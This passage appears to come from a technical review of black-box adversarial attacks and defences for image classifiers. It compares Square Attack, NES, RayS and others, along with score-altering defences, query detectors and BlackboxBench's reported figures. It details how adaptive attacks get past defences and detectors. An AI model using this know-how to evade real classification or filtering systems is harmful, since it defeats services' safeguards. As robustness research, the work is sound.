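| Parsimonious | Scores | 31.2% | 876 |
| RayS | Label | 75% | 876 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 49% | 3,371 |
| Sign-OPT | Label | 0% | – |

NES beats Parsimonious by 63 points here but trails it by 32 on one of the leaderboard's adversarially trained networks. The likely explanation is how much each attack relies on a single reading. NES combines many readings before each step and makes a new estimate for the next, so one bad estimate does limited damage. Bandits updates its estimate after every pair of queries and carries the errors forward.

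Square Attack compares each new image with the lowest margin measured so far, which under noise is partly due to luck. The lowest of 100 readings of the same image is typically 2.5 standard deviations below their average. A real improvement will therefore often look like a deterioration, and the attack will reject it. Square Attack avoids this problem in most cases because its squares change the margin by a lot.

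Parsimonious depends on stored measurements. It switches the block with the largest measured gain, which is often the block whose measurement was most inflated by noise. If noise makes a block's gain look too small, the attack may not measure that block again for a long time. Sign-OPT has a similar problem with labels. Its binary searches assume that the boundary doesn't move, and one wrong label sends a search into the wrong half of the interval.

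The order is not a fixed property of the attacks, however. With a smaller σ, NES could easily fall from first place to last.

### When does a random classifier count as fooled?

A success rate against a noisy classifier also depends on how the tester defines success. Fu and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images that an undefended WideResNet classified correctly, then added RND without running any attack. The network misclassified 2.6% of them at ν = 0.01 and 4.2% at ν = 0.02.

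Repeated queries make an accidental wrong label more likely. Suppose an unaltered image has a 1% chance of a wrong label on each query. The chance of at least one wrong label in 1,000 queries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A tester who stops at the first wrong label would then record a successful attack on an unaltered image.

A better rule separates the search from the verdict. The attack hands over one final image, and the tester submits it again with fresh noise:

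expected accuracy under attack = (1/N) × the sum over i of the probability that f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ

The probability is over the classifier's own randomness. One fresh query per image is enough to estimate the average, because the standard error with 10,000 images is at most half a percentage point. The tester should measure accuracy on unaltered images in the same way, so that errors caused by noise alone aren't attributed to the attack.

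Sometimes an attacker needs only one wrong answer, for instance to get an upload past a filter. The attacker can then submit the final image several times, which raises the chance of success, as restarts do. Success within a set number of attempts is also a legitimate measure if the tester reports that number and how often unaltered images are misclassified within the same number of attempts.

Qin and colleagues describe an attack as successful once the loss falls below zero. If a tester applies this criterion to a single noisy reading of the loss, some of the successes will be due to noise. This could inflate success rates like the 94.2% for NES.

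### Scores that point the wrong way

A defender can also mislead the attacker without randomness. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces AAA, a method that modifies the network's scores without changing the network itself, and almost never changes the predicted label.

AAA works on the margin between the two highest logits. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and, in its linear version, reflects each margin about the middle of its interval:

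reported margin = 2 × midpoint − true margin

Margins between 0 and 6 are reflected around the midpoint, 3, so a true margin of 5 is reported as 1. If the attacker finds a better image with a true margin of 4, the reported margin rises to 2. At a true margin of 1, very close to success, the reported margin is 5. Square Attack keeps only changes that lower the reported margin, so it discards the changes that reduce the true margin within this interval. It can still succeed if a single change moves the true margin into a lower interval or below zero.

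AAA is also designed to keep the scores useful as confidence levels. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. For each image, AAA adjusts the logits over 100 small optimisation steps so that the margin approaches the misleading target and the top probability approaches a calibrated value.

With AAA, an ordinary WideResNet-28 kept 80.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack at 8/255 with 2,500 queries. The best earlier defence in the comparison, an adversarially trained network, kept 67.44%. Averaged over five runs, accuracy with AAA was 81.8% after 100 queries and 81.0% after 2,500, so the attack had practically stopped lowering accuracy. The test was a little lenient because it ran Square Attack with the ImageNet setting, which starts with much smaller squares than the CIFAR-10 one. Larger squares might have jumped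 between intervals more often.

AAA is added to the undefended network that RobustBench lists at 0.0% accuracy under attack. Since AAA hardly ever changes a label, the images that fool this network still fool it with AAA in place. Practically all of the 80.59% therefore reflects Square Attack's failure to find these images. Chen and colleagues write that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness, and they present it as protection against attackers who have only the scores.

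### Attackers who know about the defence

In the linear version of AAA, the reported margin rises whenever the true margin falls, so an attacker can exploit the defense by trying to raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, in which the reported margin follows a sine wave around the true one, rising in some places and falling in others.

Fu and colleagues tested both versions with a Square Attack that switches between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever it stops making progress. On their ImageNet WideResNet, with a radius of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, accuracy with the linear version was 73.4% under the standard Square Attack and 22.2% under the switching one. With the sine version, it fell from 52.4% to 36.8%.

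Their own proposal, Dashed Line Defense, breaks the curve into short pieces so that neither direction is reliable. Within each interval, some narrow bands of true margin map to an upper line, which falls as the true margin falls, and the others map to a lower line, which rises as the true margin falls. With their settings, true margins of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.75 become 0.30, 5.23 and 0.375. Once the attacker has seen 0.30, every smaller true margin in that interval looks worse.

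The pattern is fixed because random switching between the lines would be easy to see through. The attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared, which takes three queries on average if they are equally likely. (Fu and colleagues give five, but their formula adds one where it should subtract one.)

Fu and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 results. On the ImageNet WideResNet, they tried four versions of Square Attack, and these are the accuracies that remained:

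| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 1.6% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Accepts worse images at a fixed rate | 36.4% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing accepts worse images often at first and more rarely later. Dashed Line Defense has its lowest accuracy, 60.9%, under this tactic, which is well above the lowest figures for AAA. But the undefended network keeps 58.1% accuracy under the same tactic, compared with 1.6% under the standard attack. So the tactic that did best against Dashed Line Defense is a poor attack in general. Fu and colleagues call the result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its choice. That holds only among the four tactics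 tested, and a real attacker can use others.

The attack may lower the classifier's confidence even if the label doesn't change. If only two classes have non-negligible probability, a logit margin of 5 means 99.3% confidence, and a margin of 0.30 means 57%. A user who sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer would send this one unnecessarily.

### Gradient Confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, go after the gradient itself. For each query, their defence computes how the logits respond to changes in the image. It then looks for nearby probabilities whose implied gradient points as far as possible from the true one, and keeps the top label the same. They compared it with other defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18, a radius of 0.05 and only 1,000 queries. These are the attack success rates:

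| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| RND, ν = 0.01 | 1.0 points | 41.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| AAA, sine | 0.1 points | 38.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 0 points | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 0 points | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Gradient Confusion does best against two of the three attacks. These results can't be compared with AAA's 80.59% at 8/255 because they were obtained with a larger radius and a smaller query budget.

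It is less clear why the defence works. Javeri and colleagues followed ten CIFAR-10 images through 100 iterations of Square Attack and measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores. It averaged 25 to 28 degrees, compared with 8 to 10 for AAA. But a step 28 degrees off course still makes 88% of the progress of a perfect one. By their formula, and ignoring curvature, an angle of 28 degrees would reverse about 16% of the comparisons in a random search. This should slow Square Attack down, but it should not cut its success rate from 99% to 31%. Successful attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 with no defence, so the attack mostly either succeeded quickly or got stuck. Sudden jumps in the altered scores may explain more of the defence's effect than the angle does.

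There is little evidence on adaptive attackers, and all of it comes from ImageNet. One of the two adaptive attacks queried each image ten times and averaged the outputs. Gradient Confusion is deterministic, so the ten outputs are identical and the attacker wastes nine of every ten queries. This attack succeeded on 24.0% of images against a vision transformer. The other, which reverses direction when it stalls, succeeded on 30.1%. Plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% against the same network, so neither test shows what a well-designed adaptive attack could do.

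The defence adds about 15% to the time per query. It also distorts the scores more than AAA and RND do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for RND. A sum of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. Javeri and colleagues don't report calibration error, which would show how much this distortion matters to users.

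### Watching for sequences of similar queries

Ordinary users mostly submit unrelated pictures, while an attack submits hundreds of near-copies of one picture. A service that records past queries can look for this pattern. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Ali, Azad and colleagues, reviews three recent detectors. AdvQDet compares a numerical summary of each new image with stored summaries of earlier ones. QPA links similar queries into a graph and analyzes the graph's structure. GWAD compares the changes between successive queries.

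These detectors can react quickly. The AdvQDet paper reports a first detection after three queries, and all three detectors' papers claim complete protection against a strong adaptive attack. Ali and colleagues found that these claims did not hold in broader tests, and they blame the original evaluations. The GWAD paper had not tested l-infinity attacks, the QPA paper had tested little beyond NES, and none of the three had tested repeated attacks from new random starts.

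The AdvQDet paper also does not report the rate of false alarms, and a detection rate means little without it. At one false alarm per 10,000 queries, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly flag 100 of them. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored prediction for the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm can give an honest user the wrong label. The record of past queries is also large, at about 95 gigabytes for a million users with 100 queries each.

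A detector doesn't change robust accuracy, because the same images still fool the classifier. And when an attacker makes an image on a surrogate model and submits it once, there is no sequence of queries to detect.

### Is the protection worth having?

These defences are useful in practice because many attackers can only query the model, and their attack fails if the search stalls. AAA needs no retraining and barely lowers accuracy on clean images, while adversarial training lowers it by several percentage points. For an operator whose realistic threat is someone running Square Attack from a public library, AAA may well be the better choice.

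Altering a classifier's scores protects only against attacks that use them. AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion all aim to preserve the label, so RayS, which uses only labels, would get practically the same answers as from an undefended network. Chen and colleagues play this down, arguing that label-only attacks need thousands of queries. That was true of Boundary Attack, but RayS needed a median of only 344 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, or about 83 cents' worth at Clarifai's old price. An attacker can choose the cheapest attack that still works, so making score-based attacks more expensive can't raise the attacker's cost above that of RayS.

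Noise differs because it disturbs labels too. Against RND, RayS's success rate fell to 75% and Sign-OPT's to zero. But 75% is still high, and noise does little against adversarial images made on a good surrogate model.

These methods are probably best used on top of adversarial training. Qin and colleagues found that RND improved an adversarially trained network's accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1%. In a similar test, AAA raised accuracy from 69.7% to 82.9% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.0 points to 5.9. If an attacker later finds a way around the added layer, accuracy falls back to that of the underlying network, which is about zero for an undefended network.

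## How far can published benchmark figures be compared?

The figures in the preceding sections come from papers that used different networks, radii, budgets and code. A benchmark should remove these differences by running many attacks under one set of rules. BlackboxBench, whose leaderboard supplied the success rates against RND, does this for black-box attacks. Its results for undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers are plausible, but its success rates against adversarially trained ones are so high that they conflict with RobustBench.

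### What BlackboxBench runs

Zheng and colleagues implemented 16 score-based attacks, 13 label-only attacks and 30 attacks that build images on surrogate models without querying the target. All the query-based attacks follow the same four stages: choosing a starting image, querying the target, proposing a change, and accepting or rejecting it. The shared code makes it more likely that a difference in results comes from the attacks themselves rather than their implementation.

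BlackboxBench allows untargeted attacks up to 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks up to 100,000. Its stated l-infinity radius is 0.03, slightly below 8/255. According to its code repository, the CIFAR-10 tests use the whole test set. Success rates cover only images that the target model classified correctly before the attack, and query averages cover only successful attacks.

The leaderboard has separate tables for targeted and untargeted attacks and for l-infinity and Euclidean constraints. The figures below must be the untargeted l-infinity results, because their tables include Parsimonious, SignHunter and RayS, which all search the corners of the l-infinity box, and no average in those tables exceeds 10,000 queries. "AT (ddpm)" is a network trained adversarially at 8/255 with extra images generated by a diffusion model.

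| Attack | What the attacker has | Success, undefended ResNet-50 | Mean queries | Success, AT (ddpm) | Mean queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Square Attack | Scores | 98.6% | 79 | 53.4% | 1,085 |
| SignHunter | Scores | 100% | 152 | 55.7% | 717 |
| NES | Scores | 99.8% | 395 | 21.8% | 712 |
| MCG | Scores and a surrogate | 100% | 38 | 95.6% | 635 |
| RayS | Labels | 100% | 512 | 79% | 2,216 |
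| HopSkipJump | Labels | 91% | 1,906 | 55% | 2,751 |

On the undefended ResNet-50, all 14 score-based attacks in the table succeed on at least 98.6% of images, so they differ mainly in how many queries they need. Their ranking on queries still depends on how the tester counts failures. Square Attack appears to need half as many queries as SignHunter, but it fails on 1.4% of images. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises its average to about 218, while SignHunter's stays at 152.

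Square Attack's adjusted average of 218 queries is also higher than the 147 it needed on Krone and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18, where it never failed. The networks, radii and settings differ, so neither result is evidence against the other.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

Zheng and colleagues list accuracies on unaltered images of 60.75% and 62.80% for their two adversarially trained target networks. These would be strangely low for unaltered images, since the same table gives 89.69% for a third adversarially trained network of the same design, a WideResNet-28-10, which BlackboxBench uses only in its transfer tests.

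Both numbers are almost certainly accuracies under AutoAttack that were put in the wrong column. RobustBench lists larger networks from the same two papers at 88.50% and 91.10% accuracy on unaltered images, and 64.64% and 65.88% under AutoAttack. Smaller versions would plausibly reach about 87.3% and 89.5% on unaltered images, and 60.75% and 62.80% would fit well as their accuracies under AutoAttack.

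If so, the highest success rate that AutoAttack achieved on AT (ddpm) is

1 − 60.75/87.3 ≈ 30.4%

and on the other network it is 29.8%. The estimate of ordinary accuracy hardly matters. Even if the first network classified 92% of unaltered images correctly, AutoAttack's success rate would be only 34%.

The leaderboard gives results on AT (ddpm) for 21 attacks, 18 of which have a success rate above 30.4%. This comparison combines Zheng and colleagues' success rates with the AutoAttack accuracies, and they do not make it themselves. The next table converts the success rates to measured robust accuracy. Its last column gives the minimum number of test images that each attack must have broken where AutoAttack failed.

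| Attack | Success, AT (ddpm) | Accuracy it would leave | Images that AutoAttack missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NES | 21.8% | 68% | 0 |
| AutoAttack | 30.4% | 61% | – |
| Square Attack | 53.4% | 41% | about 2,000 |
| SignHunter | 55.7% | 39% | about 2,200 |
| RayS | 79% | 18% | about 4,200 |
| MCG | 95.6% | 4% | about 5,700 |

Square Attack is the clearest case because AutoAttack already includes it, with a budget of 5,000 queries. BlackboxBench allows twice as many, but the extra queries can't explain the gap. Successful Square Attack runs in BlackboxBench averaged 1,085 queries, so at most 22% of them can have needed more than 5,000. Square Attack must therefore have broken at least 41% of the initially correct images within 5,000 queries. That is about 1,000 more images than all four parts of AutoAttack broke together, at a slightly larger radius.

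### Which explanation fits?

AutoAttack's result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a stronger attack could in principle lower it. But there is good evidence against such a large reduction. For the larger networks from the same two papers, Croce and colleagues report that an additional gradient-based attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points, or six images. They also say that RayS tends to overestimate robustness, but here it would have to find thousands of errors that AutoAttack missed.

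Chen and Gu's tests are further evidence of this. They allowed up to 40,000 queries on a network with standard adversarial training, and their results correspond to success rates of 40% for Square Attack and 38% for RayS. BlackboxBench reports higher rates, 53% and 79%, even though it allowed a quarter as many queries and its network appears considerably more robust under AutoAttack.

A different way of counting would explain only part of the gap. If the leaderboard counted images that the network already got wrong as successes, counting the same way for AutoAttack would raise its figure from 30.4% to 39.3%. Square Attack's figure would still be 14 points higher, and MCG's 56 points higher.

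A larger radius could explain much more. NATTACK lowered the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' adversarially trained network by nearly 5 points per colour level. At that rate, about four more levels would lower accuracy from 61% to 41%, and about eleven or twelve would lower it from 61% to 4%. A radius of around 0.08 could therefore explain every figure in the column, if MCG came close to the worst case and the other attacks were further from it.

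Zheng and colleagues may have used a radius larger than 0.03 for SignHunter on CIFAR-10. They list a step of 12.75 colour levels, but a radius of 0.03 allows a change of only 7.65. The listed step equals 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, a common radius in ImageNet tests. This is weak evidence, because the program may clip any change beyond the radius.

The leaderboard also contains mistakes. In one table for targeted attacks, the Evolutionary attack averages 126,788 queries against a DenseNet, although the budget was 100,000. On the ResNet-50, its mean (12,381.3 queries), median (8,654 queries) and success rate (22%) under the Euclidean constraint are identical to Sign-OPT's under the l-infinity constraint. GeoDA, another label-only attack, has identical results on the ResNet-50 under both constraints. Someone probably copied these entries into the wrong place. But isolated copying errors would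 not explain why 18 of 21 success rates are higher than AutoAttack's.

### A clue in the transfer tables

The transfer tables suggest a more systematic problem. They include the third adversarially trained network, which should classify 89.69% of unaltered images correctly. The untargeted success rates of more than two dozen attacks, each run with up to four surrogates and under both constraints, fall between 31.2% and 34.8% on this network. On an undefended network of the same design, they range from 49% to 100%.

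Such uniform results suggest that the attacks had little effect on the adversarially trained network. Zheng and colleagues imply that their success rate for transfer attacks includes images that the target already misclassified, unlike their rate for query attacks. If the network had misclassified about 31% of the images before any attack, an attack that changed no predictions would still have a success rate of about 31%. An accuracy of 89.69% on unattacked images would account for a success rate of only 10.3%.

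The targeted results, between 3.9% and 5.1% for every attack, agree with this. If a network mislabels 31% of images and the targets are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will assign about 3.4% of images to their target class by chance. With 10.3% mislabelled, the figure would be 1.1%.

One possible cause is normalisation. Many programs prepare CIFAR-10 images by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing the result by a standard deviation, typically 0.2 to 0.25. A network trained on plain values from 0 to 1 would then receive images with far too much contrast, and its accuracy would fall. The division would also make every perturbation four to five times larger, so a stated radius of 0.03 would become 0.12 to 0.15 at the network's input.

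A mistake that made the effective radius much larger would explain the uniform transfer results and the high success rates of query attacks, if it affected all three adversarially trained networks. It fits the NES result less well, because a much larger radius should have helped NES too. The query and transfer tests also use different networks and parts of the code, so a mistake in one would not necessarily affect the other.

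Running the benchmark's own program on unaltered images would settle the matter by showing whether the adversarially trained networks classify 87% to 90% of them correctly. Someone could also save the successful adversarial images, measure the largest change to any colour value, and submit the images to the same networks through RobustBench's code.

Until someone does this, the leaderboard's success rates on adversarially trained networks are poor evidence about robustness at 8/255. The ranking of the attacks may still be informative if the same fault affected all of them, but it would be the ranking at an unknown radius, and attacks can differ in how much they gain from a larger radius. When Zheng and colleagues tested attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, no attack succeeded on more than 31% of images at 1/255. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and every other attack on 100%.

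### Are labels more useful than scores?

RayS succeeds on 79% of images using labels alone, while Square Attack succeeds on 53.4% using full scores. This gap does not show that scores are useless or harmful to an attacker, because an attacker who receives scores also knows the label, and can ignore the other information and run RayS.

The best success rate available with scores is therefore at least 79% under the benchmark's conditions, whatever those were. The gap shows that RayS was the better search method in this test, not that having less information helps an attacker. A test of how much damage an attacker with scores can do should include label-only attacks, because that attacker can run them too.

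MCG's 95.6% can't show how much scores help an attack either, because MCG also has a surrogate. To measure that, a tester would have to compare the best attacks that use scores with the best that don't, giving both the same surrogate or none.

### How much could be chance?

Researchers usually test on a sample of images and want to draw conclusions about others of the same kind. If a fraction p of N independently chosen images remain correctly classified, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

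√(p(1 − p)/N)

It is largest at an accuracy of 50%:

| Test images | Standard error at 50% | Approximate 95% range |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36% to 64% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 49% to 51% |

A test on 10,000 images can therefore usually distinguish a classifier with 45% robust accuracy from one with 55%, but a test on 50 can't. For success rates, N is the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack. That is about 8,700 for AT (ddpm), which gives a standard error of about 0.5 points, so chance can't explain the 23-point gap between Square Attack and AutoAttack.

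Smaller gaps are harder to judge. On AT (ddpm), Parsimonious succeeds on 54.3% of images, 0.9 points more than Square Attack. If the two attacks had used separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Both attacks used the same images, though, and a paired comparison is usually more precise. Suppose that attack A breaks 520 of 1,000 images and attack B breaks 500. They agree on most images, but A alone breaks 35 and B alone breaks 15. The standard error of the difference is then

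√(35 + 15 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.7 points

compared with 2.2 points for two separate samples. The two-point lead is nearly three standard errors in the first case and less than one in the second. Zheng and colleagues found that some ImageNet images are hard for every attack, so this kind of agreement is likely in practice. But a reader can make the paired calculation only if the tester publishes results for each image.

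Average query counts can be less stable than success rates because a few slow successes can raise the average substantially. One hundred images that take 5,000 queries each add 50 queries to an average over 10,000 images, which is more than half of Square Attack's average on the undefended ResNet-50.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the choice of ImageNet images affected results. They drew five sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per class, and found that the average results varied little and the attacks ranked in the same order. This supports using 1,000 images to detect large differences between attacks, but it is weaker evidence that 1,000 images can reliably show gaps of a point or two.

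Results also vary with the random choices made inside the attack. The repository's sample configuration for a transfer attack fixes the random seed at 0, which makes the run repeatable but doesn't show how other seeds would perform. Running several seeds would show the spread, and their average would be a fairer figure to report than the best result, which gives the attack an advantage. Counting an image as broken if any seed succeeds amounts to using restarts.

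### Were the attacks equally well prepared?

A benchmark can give every attack the same budget and still favour some through their settings. Zheng and colleagues say they used the original papers' recommended settings where available and otherwise searched for reasonable values. But their list departs from this rule for Square Attack, with an initial p of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 where the original paper used 0.3.

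The NES settings also look crude for such small changes. The attack moves each colour value by 2.55 levels per step within a radius of 7.65, so a value that isn't near 0 or 255 can reach only seven positions. It estimates the gradient from only 15 random directions per step. If each direction takes a pair of queries, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.07, roughly half of what 50 pairs would give. The 21.8% success rate may therefore reflect these settings as much as the method.

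A new attack has an advantage if its inventors tune it carefully but run older attacks with default settings. The fairest remedy is to tune every attack with the same number of trial runs on images outside the test set, then run the final test once. Tuning on the test images may make the reported result slightly too good.

Attacks can also become tuned to a particular network over successive papers. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers have tested new attacks so often on the same two public networks, Mądry's and TRADES, that some attacks may work unusually well against those defences. BlackboxBench uses different networks, but its two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 targets for query attacks share one architecture. Their results are also very similar (79% for both under RayS, and 95.6% and 94.8% under MCG), so the second network adds little independent evidence.

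Differences in access are harder to remove than differences in tuning. On the undefended ResNet-50, MCG's median is one query, so for at least half of the images, the first version it submits fools the target. That success comes from preparation before the first query, which the query count leaves out. Comparing MCG's average of 38 queries with Square Attack's 79 therefore doesn't show which one searches better.

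*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by classifying attacks according to how much information each query returns, whether the attacker can query the target repeatedly, and what data and models the attacker has beforehand. When Suya, Suri and colleagues added surrogate models to an attack that another paper had used as a weak baseline, the stronger version overturned that paper's claim. They also recommend accounting for the attacker's own computing time.

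A similar control would help with MCG, which uses an existing query attack for its final stage and is listed as "MCG+square" in one leaderboard table for targeted attacks. A tester could compare MCG with an ordinary Square Attack that starts from an adversarial image made on the same surrogate. Any remaining advantage would then come from how MCG learns from the target, not merely from having a surrogate.

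### What a comparable result must report

Two published figures are comparable only if a reader can tell whether the conditions matched. For a black-box l-infinity attack on CIFAR-10, this requires:

- the exact model file, the way the program prepares images for it, and its accuracy on unaltered images in the same program
- the test images, with a statement of whether the success rate leaves out those that were initially wrong
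- the radius on the scale from 0 to 1, and whether the program rounds images to whole colour levels before each query
- the information each query returns, and any surrogate, including its architecture, training data and training method
- the attack's code version and settings, and how the tester chose them
- the query budget, including all restarts, and the number of random seeds
- for each image, the query at which the attack first succeeded, or a record that it failed

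The last item makes most summary statistics unnecessary, because a reader can use it to calculate query averages, the paired difference between two attacks and, for most attacks, the success rate at any smaller budget.

Testers should also publish the adversarial images. If the attack uses whole colour levels, each image takes 3,072 bytes, so all 10,000 take about 31 megabytes before compression. Anyone with the model could then check that every change stays within the radius and that every reported success produces a wrong label. For AT (ddpm), they could check within minutes whether MCG broke more than 5,000 images that AutoAttack missed.

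## What do CIFAR-10 results say about attacks on systems in use?

Whether adversarial images exist close to the test images is a separate question from whether an attacker with limited access would find them, though readers often use one CIFAR-10 figure to answer both. For the undefended network with AAA added, adversarial images exist within 8/255 of practically every test image, but Square Attack failed to find one for about 80% of the test images.

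RobustBench assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, so its results show whether adversarial examples exist. Whether an outsider would succeed against a real service also depends on factors that CIFAR-10 tests usually leave out, such as whether the service checks images for tampering and what the attacker loses when an attempt fails.

### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to spot?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the RobustBench ranking is a poor guide to practical robustness. They say that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are strong enough for a simple program to detect, and that results on small images generalise poorly to larger ones.

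Their detector comes from *SpectralDefense* (2021). It describes each colour channel as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and passes the strength of each wave to a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees. One version sees only the image, while another also sees the network's internal activations. Lorenz and colleagues attacked an undefended network and counted a success only if the image also got past the detector:

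success under detection = attack success rate × share of adversarial images that the detector misses

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the image-only detector flagged all of them, so AutoAttack's success rate under detection was 0%. The rate was 53% for DeepFool and 43% for C&W, two attacks that look for the smallest Euclidean change.

The detector that misses 53% of DeepFool's images performs about as well as random guessing. If the tests contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the published scores imply that it flagged 47% of the altered ones and 42% of the unaltered ones. The detector for AutoAttack flagged about 8% of unaltered images. Such different false-alarm rates suggest that Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack. A real service wouldn't know which attack to expect, and few services could accept flagging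 one in 13 unaltered uploads.

The experiment also provides little evidence about black-box attacks. AutoAttack runs Square Attack only on images where its gradient-based attacks failed, and ordinary PGD alone succeeded on 99% of the images in this experiment. Square Attack can therefore have produced few, if any, of the images given to the detector.

Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test at smaller radii and on ImageNet pictures shrunk to three sizes. The table shows how often AutoAttack both fooled the network and got past the image-only detector:

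| Images | 8/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 0.0% | 0.3% | 9.8% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 11.0% | 27.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels wide | 4.3% | 19.3% | 40.0% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels wide | 0.7% | 17.0% | 41.0% | 47.3% |

At 8/255, detection gets easier as the ImageNet images get larger, but an attacker can use a smaller perturbation. At 1/255, AutoAttack still fooled the ImageNet networks on almost every image, and the detector's accuracy was close to chance. A version of the detector that uses internal activations missed only about 6% of these images.

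The critique is therefore right that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images far more than is needed to fool an undefended network. But RobustBench mostly ranks adversarially trained networks, which smaller changes often fail to fool, and Lorenz and colleagues tested none of these.

### Detectors can be attacked too

None of these attacks tried to avoid the detector, so *SpectralDefense* leaves open how well its detector would work against one that did. Such attacks have defeated earlier detectors. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods by taking each detector into account in the attack's loss. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, broke four newer detectors, three of them on CIFAR-10. Their attacks reduced the protected classifiers'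 accuracy to 0%, and the detectors did worse than random guessing.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that robust detection implies a kind of robust classification. Suppose that a classifier with a detector labels an unaltered image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within 8 colour levels. Someone could then build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust on that image up to 4 levels. Given a version altered by at most 4 levels, the new classifier works as follows:

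1. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within 4 levels for an image that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

The search can always succeed, because the original image lies within 4 levels and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so its label must be correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof helps test whether a claim is plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, Tramèr found that the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

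The same test applies to the CIFAR-10 detector. The network had 87% ordinary accuracy, and the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of unaltered images. If the detector caught every adversarial image at 8/255, not only AutoAttack's, that would imply a classifier with about 80% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr puts the best robust accuracy at the time without extra training data at about 79%, and that required adversarial training. The DeepFool results already show that the detector misses many adversarial images.

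### Do people still see the same thing?

A change of 8/255 is supposed to leave an image's true class unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) checked this on the network that now leads RobustBench with 73.71%. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 images that the network got wrong under AutoAttack. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

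If people would recognise all 7,371 images the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted equations to the results of training runs of different sizes, which predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. The two figures are close, but the equations extrapolate far beyond the actual runs, and the three people tested all belonged to the research team.

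People did about 25% better on the unaltered versions, so the attack obscured many pictures. Some were probably hard from the start, since the network got 632 of the 2,629 wrong before any attack.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. This score may be too high, because AutoAttack doesn't check whether people can still recognise an image. It may have found an unrecognisable version when a recognisable one would also have fooled the network.

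Invalid images are probably less common when the target is an undefended network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images made to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. Doubt about whether images are valid therefore matters most at the top of the ranking, where a few points separate the leaders.

Later evidence is more limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes showing a lecture audience two pictures whose pixel values had been changed by at most 8/255, along with a short list of possible classes. Most people labeled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the model did. Neither picture showed a CIFAR-10 class, and two examples can't establish how often this happens.

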